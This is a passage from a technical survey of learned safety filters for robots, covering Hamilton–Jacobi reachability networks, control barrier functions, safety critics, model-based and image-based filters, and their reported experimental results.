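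To compare methods, they shrank each learned set until a statistical test supported a 99.9% safety rate inside it, then measured what remained. For the drone, the true safe set covers 26.2% of the state space. The combined method retained 24.6% of the state space, and plain DeepReach retained nothing. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the combined method retained 93.7% and plain DeepReach 71.3%. A network trained on labels alone retained 43.0% for the quadrotor, even though it had 15 times as many labels as the combined method. The labels are noisy and sparse, and the equation fills in the values between them.

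The racing car's value function also served as a filter. The nominal controller, which imitated an expert planner, crashed in all 30 test runs after an average of 36 metres. With the filter, it completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision and averaged 187 metres.

### Adjustable caution and one-sided errors

A safety value function with no discount is an awkward barrier if the gain has to change later. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, add a decay rate γ to the equation:

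min{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H + γV } = 0

The extra term lets a positive value fall at a rate of up to γV, the same allowance that the gain α gives in a CBF-QP. The network takes γ as an input, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it. The boundary of the exact safe set is the same for every γ. Exact value functions often have kinks, where the gradient that the CBF-QP needs does not exist, but the network is smooth everywhere because it consists of sine functions.

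Kim, Sharpless and colleagues compared this network with a neural CBF trained on labels, in a problem with three cars that can steer but not change speed. In simulation, with γ at zero and a CBF-QP filtering the nominal controller, 28.4% of runs began in the neural CBF's safe set and ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% for the reachability network. On hardware, with γ at 0.5, the robots had 4.2 collisions a minute with the neural CBF and 0.4 with the reachability network. They also reached about 50% more goals with the reachability network. Each hardware figure is an average over five minutes of driving.

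Part of the gap probably comes from the labels. The neural CBF was trained on data in which a state was labelled safe if all the cars were at least 0.6 metres apart, with a collision defined as two cars coming within 0.4 metres of each other. Two cars facing each other at 0.6 metres cannot turn away in time at the speeds used, so some of the safe labels were wrong. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much simple labels can hurt a label-based method than of how well the method would do with good ones.

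Errors in the Hamilton–Jacobi residual are dangerous in only one direction. If ∂V/∂t + H is negative, even the best action cannot maintain the network's value, so that value is too high and a state where failure is unavoidable may be classified as safe. If it is positive where V lies below g, the value is too low and the filter is overcautious. DeepReach penalises both errors equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) instead apply a heavy penalty wherever ∂V/∂t + H falls below a small positive margin ε, so that moderate errors still leave the value on the safe side. A second penalty prevents the network from classifying every state as unsafe. They prove that an exact solution of their modified problem lies below the true value by at most ε times the remaining time. With ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, for example, the value is at most 0.02 too low.

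The same margin covers errors in the dynamics that change H by no more than ε. On four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, ConDR had a lower rate of unsafe states classified as safe and fewer collisions than both DeepReach and a version of DeepReach guided by simulated labels. The proof assumes that the network meets the condition everywhere, but training can only check it at sampled points.

Other recent work changes which states the network is trained on. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach uses data inefficiently because it samples states uniformly, when what matters is the boundary of the safe set, which is hard to approximate in complex systems. Park and Tu simulate the system under the best control and disturbance according to the current network, add some noise, and train on the states these runs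 visit. This removes the need for simulated labels and for working backwards from the deadline. Their solver often matched the label-guided version of DeepReach on safety and had lower overall error.

All of these methods need H at every training point, and computing H requires the best action at that point. For some machines, no formula gives that action. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) handles these machines by running a numerical optimisation inside the training loop. For many robots, the best action is much easier to find.

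### VertexCBF: searching only the extreme actions

Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, train a network to be both a safety value function and a barrier. They drop the deadline, because a filter that runs indefinitely needs a function that does not depend on time. Without disturbances, the equation becomes

min{ g(x) − V(x), H(x, ∇V) } = 0

Removing time means the network no longer has to be trained backwards from a deadline, but it also allows false solutions again. If V is the same constant everywhere, its gradient is zero, so H is zero, and the equation holds as long as the constant is no larger than the smallest value of g. A network that outputs −5 for every state of the cart can therefore have a residual of zero and classify the whole track as unsafe. The version with a deadline rules this out by requiring V(x, T) = g(x).

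Derajić and colleagues therefore add labels, which they compute using the structure of the dynamics. As in a CBF-QP, the action u enters the dynamics linearly, so the rate of change of V is also linear in u. The allowed actions form a box or a similar shape with flat sides, and a linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, or *vertex*. For the cart, the vertices are full braking and full acceleration, and full braking is the best action when the cart is heading toward the wall. For a quadrotor with four independently limited inputs, the set of allowed actions has 16 vertices.

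To label a state, the program searches a tree of action sequences. At each time step it tries every vertex, simulates the result, and records the smallest margin so far on each branch. The label is the largest of these minimum margins among the complete sequences. M vertices and K steps give M^K sequences, which is more than a million for an inverted pendulum with two vertices and 20 steps. The search therefore keeps only the best partial sequences at each step, 500 of them for the pendulum.

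The cart example shows the errors this causes. From p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the best sequence brakes fully until the cart stops. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the simplest simulation method, which Derajić and colleagues use, gives a smallest margin of 0.14 instead of the true 0.18. Shorter steps bring the label closer to the true value. If the search accidentally discards the best branch, the label is also too low, which only makes the filter more cautious.

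A search that stops too soon can label an unsafe state as safe. From p = 0.5 and v = 1.2, where a collision is certain, four steps of full braking take the cart to p = 0.92. It has not yet hit the wall, so the label is +0.08 and the state counts as safe. This error is possible because the search, unlike the predictive filter's plan, does not have to end with the cart at rest. Derajić and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated underwater vehicle. With a search horizon of 0.8 seconds, shorter than the vehicle's braking time, 3.9% of the states that the network classified as safe led to failure. A horizon of 4 seconds reduced this to about 1.2%.

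The network does not output V itself. It outputs a *residual* r(x), in a different sense from the equation error above, which a final layer keeps from being negative:

V(x) = g(x) − r(x)

V can then never exceed g, so the learned safe set cannot overlap the failure set, however badly training goes. This form also makes a constant V harder to reach, because r would have to copy the shape of g exactly. The full loss is

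L = λ × average of min{ r(x), H(x, ∇V) }² + (1 − λ) × average of (V(x) − label)²

with the equation checked on a dense set of unlabelled states and the labels on a sparser one. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. For the pendulum, any λ from 0 to 0.5 worked well. At 0.7 the learned safe set was empty, and at 0.9 every state in it led to failure.

### Measuring a learned safe set

Derajić and colleagues tested each network by simulation. They drew about half of the starting states from inside the learned safe set and half from outside, and ran the policy that always picks the vertex with the fastest rise in V. Three numbers summarise the outcome:

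- The *false-safe rate* is the share of states inside the learned set from which the system fails.
- The *false-unsafe rate* is the share of states outside it from which the system stays safe.
- The *effective safe volume* is the fraction of the state space inside the learned set, multiplied by one minus the false-safe rate.

Evaluating a learned safe set requires both its false-safe rate and its effective volume. An empty set produces no false-safe errors but has an effective volume of zero. A set that covers 40% of the state space with a false-safe rate of 10% has an effective volume of 0.36, but whether it is acceptable depends on the false-safe rate.

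The tests lasted only three to five seconds, and the learned policy had full control. A real filter faces a harder test because a nominal controller keeps pushing the system towards the boundary. In the three-car simulations of Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, no run that began in the reachability network's safe set ended in a collision when the learned policy had sole control. When a CBF-QP filtered a nominal controller at γ = 1, runs that began in that set and ended in a collision made up 2.2% of all runs.

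Derajić and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 13 state variables. The first used the equation alone. The second added labels from *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which simulates many random action sequences and gives more weight to the best ones. The third was VertexCBF, with its tree-search labels. Both labelling methods used the same horizon, and MPPI sampled as many sequences per round as the tree search kept. The table gives averages over five training runs for three of the systems.

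| System | Training | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding an obstacle (4 state variables) | Equation only | 4.7% | 15.5% | 0.86 |
| | MPPI labels | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.91 |
| | VertexCBF | 1.2% | 5.0% | 0.91 |
| Landing rocket (7) | Equation only | 76.5% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| | MPPI labels | 56.4% | 3.0% | 0.02 |
| | VertexCBF | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.24 |
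| Quadrotor (13) | Equation only | 5.8% | 11.2% | 0.88 |
| | MPPI labels | 1.2% | 9.5% | 0.91 |
| | VertexCBF | 1.1% | 10.1% | 0.91 |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. The quadrotor has almost twice as many as the rocket, but all three methods handled it fairly well, probably because most of its state space is far from the single obstacle. The rocket has to stay inside a narrowing funnel at limited speed, and only VertexCBF found a usable safe set for it.

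Across all 15 systems, VertexCBF had the highest or joint highest effective volume, and its false-safe rate never exceeded 1.2%. Equation-only training with the residual form worked on simple systems but failed badly on several others. Without the residual form, it produced an empty safe set on 14 of the 15 systems. Training on MPPI labels gave a lower false-safe rate than VertexCBF on five systems but an empty safe set on three, including the vertical drone. MPPI mostly samples intermediate actions, which are rarely the best ones when a machine is about to fail.

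The MPPI baseline reproduces only how Feng, Qiu and Bansal generate labels. It omits their gradual training in time and repeated improvement of the labels, so the results do not show that VertexCBF beats their complete method. On a vertical drone with the same limits, their complete method retained a safe set of 56.5% of the state space after the statistical test, close to VertexCBF's effective volume of 0.58.

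It is also unclear how much the Hamilton–Jacobi equation contributes to VertexCBF. For four of the 15 systems, including the underwater vehicle and a model of a four-legged robot's trunk, Derajić and colleagues set λ to zero, so the network learned from labels alone. That worked because tree search produced good labels, but the search can be slow. For the underwater vehicle, which has 64 vertices, labeling took just over three hours on one graphics card, and training took five minutes. The computation required grows quickly with the number of vertices and the length of the search, and Derajić and colleagues expect it to be impractical for a full humanoid robot.

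They also ran the learned barrier on a delivery robot, using a CBF-QP to filter commands from a planner that did not account for safety. In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the robot's path, and the robot avoided them every time. In the trial they describe in detail, the barrier's value dipped slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed, which should not happen if the model is exact. The training model assumed perfect wheels and sensors, but the real robot slips when it turns and detects people after a short delay. The robot still avoided a collision because they had trained the barrier with 5 centimetres added to the radius of the robot and of each pedestrian.

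## How is a filter learned without a model of the dynamics?

The training methods in the previous section need the equations of motion, but nobody can write down usable equations for a soft silicone arm or an open bag of sweets. A learner can still record *transitions*, each containing a state x, the action u the machine took, the safety margin g(x), and the next state x′. Model-free methods train a filter directly on these records. Other methods first use them to train a model of the dynamics, then build a filter on that model.

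### The safety Bellman equation and its discount

Without disturbances, the recursion from the introduction becomes the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }

The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value the machine can reach next.

Suppose a cart stands at the edge of a patch of ice, 4 metres from a wall. It can stay there by keeping its brakes on, but if it rolls forward, it slides to 3, 2 and 1 metres and then hits the wall, whatever it does. The margin is the distance to the wall, or −1 if the cart has hit it. The true value is 4 at the edge and −1 everywhere on the ice.

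At the edge, the equation is V = min{4, max(V, −1)}, and every number from −1 to 4 satisfies it, so the result of repeated updates depends on the initial guess. If a network starts with 0 for every state except the collision, the edge stays at 0. If it starts with −5, the edge rises to −1 and stays there, so a filter would treat a safe state as unsafe. A grid solver avoids this by starting from V = g, but a neural network's estimates drift during training.

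Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }

The table applies it to the cart with γ = 0.8, starting from 0 and holding the collision at −1.

| State | Margin | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Final value | True value |
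|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the ice | 4 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.95 | 4 | 4 |
| On ice, 3 m away | 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −1 |
| On ice, 2 m away | 2 | 0.40 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −1 |
| On ice, 1 m away | 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1 |

For example, in the second update the edge gets 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 1.44, because staying put (0.80) has a higher value than rolling forward (0.60). Each update reduces the largest gap between any two guesses by at least a fifth. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*, and repeating it leads to the same answer from every starting guess. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues show the same property for a related formulation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, and point out that it makes it possible to use reinforcement learning on reachability problems.

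The discount also introduces a bias. Three metres from the wall, the cart is certain to crash, yet its final value is +0.54. The formula mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value, so any error makes the discounted value too high. A filter that used it could classify states as safe when a crash is unavoidable, particularly if the crash is far off. With γ = 0.99 the same state gets −0.91, but the value at the edge then needs about 370 updates to come within 0.1 of its true value, compared with 17 for γ = 0.8. Training can therefore start with a strong discount and gradually weaken it, as So and colleagues did for their policy value functions.

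In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) describe another form, which multiplies only the next state's value by γ. It gives every doomed state on the ice a negative value and every safe state, including the edge, a value of 0. This function separates safe from unsafe states, but it gives no warning as the system approaches the boundary and has no gradient that a CBF-QP could use to build a constraint. Ganai and colleagues add that learning converges faster with the 2019 form. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines the value through a cost that builds up over time, and proves that the value is negative on exactly the unsafe states.

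### Judging an action with a safety critic

A filter that has only V still needs a model when it runs, because it must predict where the proposed action leads. A *safety critic* avoids the prediction by assigning a value to each pair of state and action:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

During training, x′ is the next state in the record. At the edge of the ice, Q is 4 for braking and −1 for rolling forward. The filter can therefore reject rolling forward without a model of the ice.

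The simplest way to use a critic is to pass the nominal action if its Q exceeds a threshold and otherwise apply the action with the highest Q. This is the switching filter again, with the same abrupt interventions. A gentler filter adapts the CBF condition. For a controller that acts in steps, the condition is V(x′) ≥ (1 − α)V(x), with α between 0 and 1. Since Q(x, u) is never larger than V(x′), it is enough to require

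Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) V(x), where V(x) = max over u of Q(x, u)

The filter then searches the actions that meet this requirement for the one closest to the nominal action. A neural critic's output can be a nonlinear function of the action, so this search is generally not a quadratic program. If the action has only a few variables, the filter can sample many candidates, discard those that fail the requirement and keep the one closest to the nominal action.

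*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested a critic-based CBF filter with 83 people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car racing simulator. Compared with unassisted driving, the filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. Drivers also felt more comfortable and more in control than with a filter that switched at the last moment, and safety was at least as good.

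Some critics estimate a probability of failure instead of a margin. This suits machines with random dynamics, where almost every state carries some risk, as Ganai and colleagues note. Discounting also lowers these estimates. With γ = 0.9, a certain crash 20 steps away has a discounted probability of only 0.12, so the right threshold depends on how early the filter has to act.

### A safety filter from ordinary Q-learning

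Standard reinforcement learning software adds up rewards and has no built-in way to take the smallest margin. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, therefore keep the usual sum and design a reward that makes its sign indicate safety. While the system stays out of the failure set, it earns between 0 and 1 per step, depending on its distance from that set. If it enters the failure set at step t, it receives

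−1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ))

The penalty grows with t to cancel the discount. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a machine is bound to crash after 20 steps. It can first collect up to 8.8 in discounted rewards. A fixed penalty of 10 would be discounted to 1.2, leaving a total of +7.6, so the starting state would look safe. The growing penalty is 82 at step 20, which discounts to exactly 10 and makes the total −1.2. If the values are exact, the safe states are therefore those with values above zero. The state must include the time because the penalty depends on it, and training runs need a maximum length to keep the penalty finite.

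Sue and colleagues use this critic in a switching filter. They train it alongside a task policy on the same runs, but each learner has its own data store and reward. This lets them attach the filter to a different task policy later.

They tested it on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The shortest route to its goal crosses a forbidden circle. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The safety rate is the share of test episodes without a violation.

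| Method | Total reward | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Constrained reinforcement learning with an adjustable cost weight | 2.8 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |
| Task policy with the learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filtered policy earned the most reward among the methods with no violations. However, its reward had a standard deviation of 3.4 across training runs, and Sue and colleagues chose the filter's threshold, 67.38, by parameter search. A higher threshold made the car safer but reduced its reward. When they attached the filter to four policies from outside its training, including one that acted at random, three had no violations and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

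Sue and colleagues also used the filter to keep a soft robotic limb within 30 degrees of vertical. Heated metal coils bend the limb, which can then only cool passively, so its motion is hard to predict. The simulator they trained on recorded motion had a typical error of about 15 degrees, half the permitted range. The filter kept the real limb within bounds, but only with the threshold raised to 90, which made the filter very conservative. They warn that it may stop the machine from making any progress when the task conflicts strongly with safety.

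### Learning the constraint directly

A CBF-QP uses its barrier function only to produce a linear constraint on the action, a(x)·u ≥ b(x). For the cart in the second section, with p = 0.5, v = 0.8 and α = 1, this was −0.8u ≥ 0.62. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to output a(x) and b(x) without learning a barrier function. The boundary a(x)·u = b(x) is the *discriminating hyperplane*, which separates the actions the filter allows from those it rejects. The rest of the filter is the same as in a CBF-QP.

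The supervised method needs a known safe set but no equations of motion. It samples states in the set, holds various actions for a short *lookahead time*, and labels each action by whether the system is still in the set at the end. For a pendulum, the training data covered 10,000 sampled states with 300 actions each. Training penalises the network for putting actions on the wrong side of the boundary between safe and unsafe, with ten times more weight on unsafe actions classified as safe.

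The lookahead time has much the same effect as the gain α in a CBF-QP. With a lookahead of 0.1 seconds, the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 is still allowed to accelerate fully. With 0.5 seconds, it must brake at 0.47 m/s² or more, and with 1 second, at 0.63 m/s² or more. Lavanakul and colleagues also found that a longer lookahead made the filter act earlier in a simulation of a vehicle that had to avoid a circular region. If the lookahead is too long, there may be no action that qualifies.

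Where no safe set is available, the filter is trained with reinforcement learning. The policy outputs a constraint on the machine's actions and earns a reward for every step the machine stays out of the failure set. During training, the machine usually takes a random action that satisfies the constraint and occasionally takes one that may violate it.

Both versions performed well on a cart that balances a pole and must stay within half a metre of the centre. Lavanakul and colleagues used each filter, without retraining it, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned three tasks. The supervised filter allowed no violations, and the reinforcement learning version allowed far fewer than a constrained version of PPO. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables, they used only the reinforcement learning version, because designing a safe set for the supervised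 one would have been hard. The filtered policy earned about as much reward as unconstrained PPO but broke the height limit about as often as constrained PPO. Lavanakul and colleagues observed that the running policy visited different states from those in the filter's training.

### Deep QP Safety Filter

*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that a constraint trained only to prolong survival may be too conservative, because nothing ties it to the maximal safe set. Kim and Kim's filter also ends in a quadratic program, but they derive its constraint from the discounted safety value. They assume that the action enters the dynamics linearly and that the machine can measure its own margin g, but they do not need to know the equations of motion.

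One network estimates the value V(x). Another estimates how fast V changes under each action:

rate(x, u) = a(x)·u − max over u′ of a(x)·u′ + b(x)

The first two terms cancel for the best action, so b(x) is the fastest rate at which V can rise. For the cart moving at 0.8 m/s, a is −0.8 and b is 0. The formula gives a rate of 0 for full braking and −1.6 for full acceleration, which matches the exact dynamics.

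Each network's training target depends on the other network. V should describe the best possible control, but the recorded action may have been poor. The target for V therefore takes the smaller of the current margin and the discounted next value, then adds back the loss due to that action, as estimated from the rate. The target for the rate is the change in value over one time step, divided by the length of the step. Kim and Kim prove that each update is a contraction while the other network stays fixed. Both networks change during training, so Kim and Kim compute the targets with slowly updated copies, as is common in reinforcement learning.

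The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²
subject to rate(x, u) + αV(x) ≥ 0, with u within the machine's limits

The learning target does not depend on the gain α, so an operator can change α after training. The program has a solution whenever b(x) + αV(x) is at least zero. If an inaccurate network makes it infeasible, the filter applies the action with the highest estimated rate.

The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units for most systems. The training data comes from passing random commands through the partly trained filter. Kim and Kim train two value networks and use the lower estimate for the next state, which counteracts overestimation. During training, they also raise the discount factor per time step from about 0.905 to 0.9999, which removes most of the bias caused by discounting.

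They first tested the method on a cart that had to stay within 1.4 metres of the centre, a problem with an exact solution. The learned values and rates agreed closely with that solution for time steps from 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. After training on four systems, they called the filter a million times and counted how often the program had no solution. This never happened on the cart, the single inverted pendulum or the double inverted pendulum. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground, it happened in 0.2343% of calls, or about 2,300 times. These counts measure only whether the program had a solution, which it can have even when the constraint is wrong.

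Kim and Kim then trained PPO with the filter in place on the double pendulum and Hopper. They gave the pendulum two tasks that conflicted with safety, one rewarding distance from the centre and the other rewarding speed. The filtered policy learned faster, reached higher rewards and failed much less often during training than unfiltered PPO, constrained PPO or PPO with a discriminating hyperplane. All four used the same PPO settings. A switching filter built from the same value network did worse. Kim and Kim take this as evidence that abrupt corrections do not suit such unstable machines, but they tried only one switching threshold, 0.2, and a better-tuned switching filter might have narrowed the gap.

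Other recent filters have a structure that makes them easier to check after training. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a network whose layers follow the steps of a quadratic program solver. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) searches for counterexamples to a learned critic and trains the critic further to correct them until no new ones appear.

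### Planning with learned dynamics

A model-free filter learns where the boundary is partly by crossing it. Kim and Kim's training runs end whenever the margin becomes negative, a failure that is harmless in simulation but could destroy a real machine. A model learned from data collected under a cautious controller can predict the effects of other actions before the machine tries them.

The model may be wrong where it has little data. If it wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar manoeuvre is safe, a predictive filter may choose that manoeuvre for its plan.

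Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this with UPSi, a filter that uses five networks trained on the same data. Each predicts the average next state and the amount of random noise. The networks tend to agree where they have seen enough data and disagree elsewhere. For a single state variable, the certainty of a prediction is

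noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

If the noise variance is 0.09 and the disagreement is 0.01, the certainty is 0.9. If the disagreement grows to 0.09, the certainty falls to 0.5. UPSi accepts a plan only if its certainty stays above a threshold, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 in the tests.

UPSi also surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain every state the noise could produce. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraints and end inside a terminal safe set. This set starts as the region where the initial cautious controller works, and it grows as UPSi finds reliable routes back to it. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains all reachable states if the model is unbiased in familiar regions and does not underestimate the noise, and if the limits on how sharply the dynamics can change are known. In 100,000 simulated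 runs of a cart with a pole, no path left the tube.

The tests with reinforcement learning used a simplified version of the filter that breaks this guarantee. The tube no longer accounted for all modelling errors, and for the drone it covered only 40% of the predicted noise distribution. When the filter found no valid plan, it continued with the previous one. Once that ran out, it passed the nominal action unchanged.

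UPSi was compared with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses several networks but has no certainty requirement. The times below are the lowest and highest averages over eight training runs.

| | Pendulum (2 state variables) | Cart with a pole (4) | Drone (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
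| Seconds per decision, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10–26 |
| Seconds per decision, XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.05 | 5–37 |

UPSi led to fewer safety violations during training than XMPSC, especially for the cart and the drone, and the final policies earned about as much reward as unfiltered ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned UPSi's settings by grid search but used XMPSC's published settings, so part of the improvement may come from tuning. UPSi also intervened more often. It corrected the trained drone policy in 81% to 100% of steps, though the corrections may have been tiny. The filter takes ten seconds or more per decision, which is far too slow for a real drone.

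*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to do more of this work before deployment. The method trains a filter inside the learned model and counts both collisions and leaving the region where the model is accurate as failures. The filter therefore steers the machine away from unfamiliar situations as well as dangerous ones.

### Filters that work from camera images

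The filters described so far all need a list of state variables and a way to measure the margin. Neither exists for a robot that must not spill the contents of a bag, although a spill is easy to see in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a filter from such photographs.

The method starts with a *world model*, a pair of networks trained on recorded images and actions. One network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, which provides the state variables. The other provides the dynamics by predicting how an action changes the latent state.

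A third network replaces the margin g. It learns from images labelled safe or failed, and its output is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. The labels only need to mark failures that have already happened, such as sweets on the table, which avoids the labelling problem of neural CBFs. The discounted safety Bellman equation is then used to identify earlier states from which failure is unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues solve it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so this stage causes no further real spills.

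The method was first tested on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem whose exact answer can be computed on a grid. The world model was trained on 2,000 random drives. The filter received only images and the car's heading, but it misclassified only 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a filter trained on the true state. From 250 starting points where the car could be kept safe, the image-based fallback policy succeeded in 240 cases and the policy using the true state in 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

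In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the filter's value became negative halfway through, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier reacted only once they had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues compared their latent filter with SQRL, a critic that estimates the probability of failure, over 50 runs each.

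| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10, but one run in five still failed, and the size of the improvement is uncertain with so few runs. The difference in unfinished runs is clearer, since SQRL came close to the latent filter's failure rate only at a threshold that stopped most attempts.

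The task for a real robot arm was to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 random trajectories, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and people labelled the spills. When a human operator pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter overrode the motion. The filter slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

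Nakamura and colleagues also attached the filter to two policies trained on human demonstrations. The first learned from lifts of a secretly sealed bag, so it picked up a dangerous grip. It spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The second policy learned from careful lifts, and the filter did not impede it.

The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, but that the learned dynamics did not match how they move.

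## How far can a learned filter be trusted?

A filter built on an exact control barrier function (CBF) keeps the system in the safe set, whatever the nominal controller outputs. A filter built on a trained network loses this guarantee because training checks the CBF condition only at sampled states. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) describe losing the guarantee as a trade-off for handling larger systems.

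### How small errors let dangerous actions through

If a network trained to output h = 1 − p − v²/2 for the cart with a wall at 1 metre is always 2 centimetres too high, the filter behaves as if the wall stood at 1.02 metres. A controller that keeps accelerating can then hit the real wall at up to 0.2 m/s. A designer who knows the size of this error can cancel it by treating values below 0.02 as unsafe.

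Errors in the gradient are harder to cancel. A CBF-QP uses the slope of h to calculate how each action will change h, and the slope can be badly wrong where the value is almost right. Suppose the network's output ripples around the true value as the speed changes, with an error of at most 1 centimetre and a ripple every 0.063 m/s. This changes the slope by up to 1. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the true slope with respect to speed is −0.8, so the network's slope could be +0.2. With a gain of 5, the correct rule limits acceleration to at most 0.125 m/s². With the network's slope, the rule instead requires an acceleration of at least −0.5 m/s², so the filter allows full acceleration and rejects full braking.

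The nominal controller determines which of these errors matter. A controller that brakes early rarely brings the cart near the boundary of the safe set, while one that always accelerates keeps it at the boundary all the way to the wall. The CBF-QP picks the allowed action closest to the nominal one, so with the second controller the cart will accelerate too hard wherever the network allows it.

The filter also changes the machine's path, which can take it to states the training data did not cover. The usual remedy is to run the machine with the filter, label the states it reaches, retrain the filter, and repeat until the training data match the states reached in use. On a real machine, this risks failures while the filter is only partly trained.

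### Conservative barriers from recorded data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a filter from a fixed set of recordings, with no new runs. They start with a neural CBF trained on states labelled safe or unsafe, and they learn the dynamics from the same recordings. They then add a penalty on unfamiliar actions. At each safe recorded state x, the program samples random actions, predicts the next state x′ for each, and pushes down a smoothed maximum of the barrier's values there:

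penalty = w × average over safe states x of τ ln Σ exp(B(x′)/τ)

Here B is the barrier, the sum runs over the sampled actions, w is a weight and τ controls the smoothing. The ordinary penalties keep the barrier's value high at safe states that appear in the recordings. Elsewhere nothing counteracts the new penalty, so it lowers the barrier's value and the filter steers the machine back towards states like those in the recordings.

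The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for reinforcement learning from recorded data. It lowers the estimated reward of actions missing from the data and raises the estimates for recorded actions. Tabbara and Sibai leave out the increase so that the penalty does not distort the barrier where there is good data.

In the navigation tests, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. The filter receives either the agent's position or a 64-by-64-pixel image from above. The tests compare the conservative CBF with the same neural CBF without the new penalty and with an *in-distribution barrier function* (iDBF), which learns from safe runs and labels states as unsafe if only unusual actions lead to them.

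The table pairs each filter with three nominal controllers. The first, a PD controller, uses a simple formula to compute its command from the distance to the goal. It heads for the goal and ignores the obstacle. The other two are networks, one that imitates all the recordings and one that imitates only the safe ones. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage with a collision. A run can count towards both.

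| Input | Nominal controller | No filter | Neural CBF | Conservative CBF | iDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | PD | not reported | 91.6 / 0 | 91.0 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| | Imitates all runs | 96.2 / 21.8 | 95.2 / 0 | 95.4 / 0 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| | Imitates safe runs | 93.6 / 6.4 | 93.8 / 0 | 92.8 / 0 | 7.8 / 0 |
| Images | PD | not reported | 34 / 20 | 58 / 4 | 94 / 80 |
| | Imitates all runs | 98 / 36 | 68 / 6 | 86 / 0 | 96 / 14 |
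| | Imitates safe runs | 92 / 22 | 78 / 16 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 10 |

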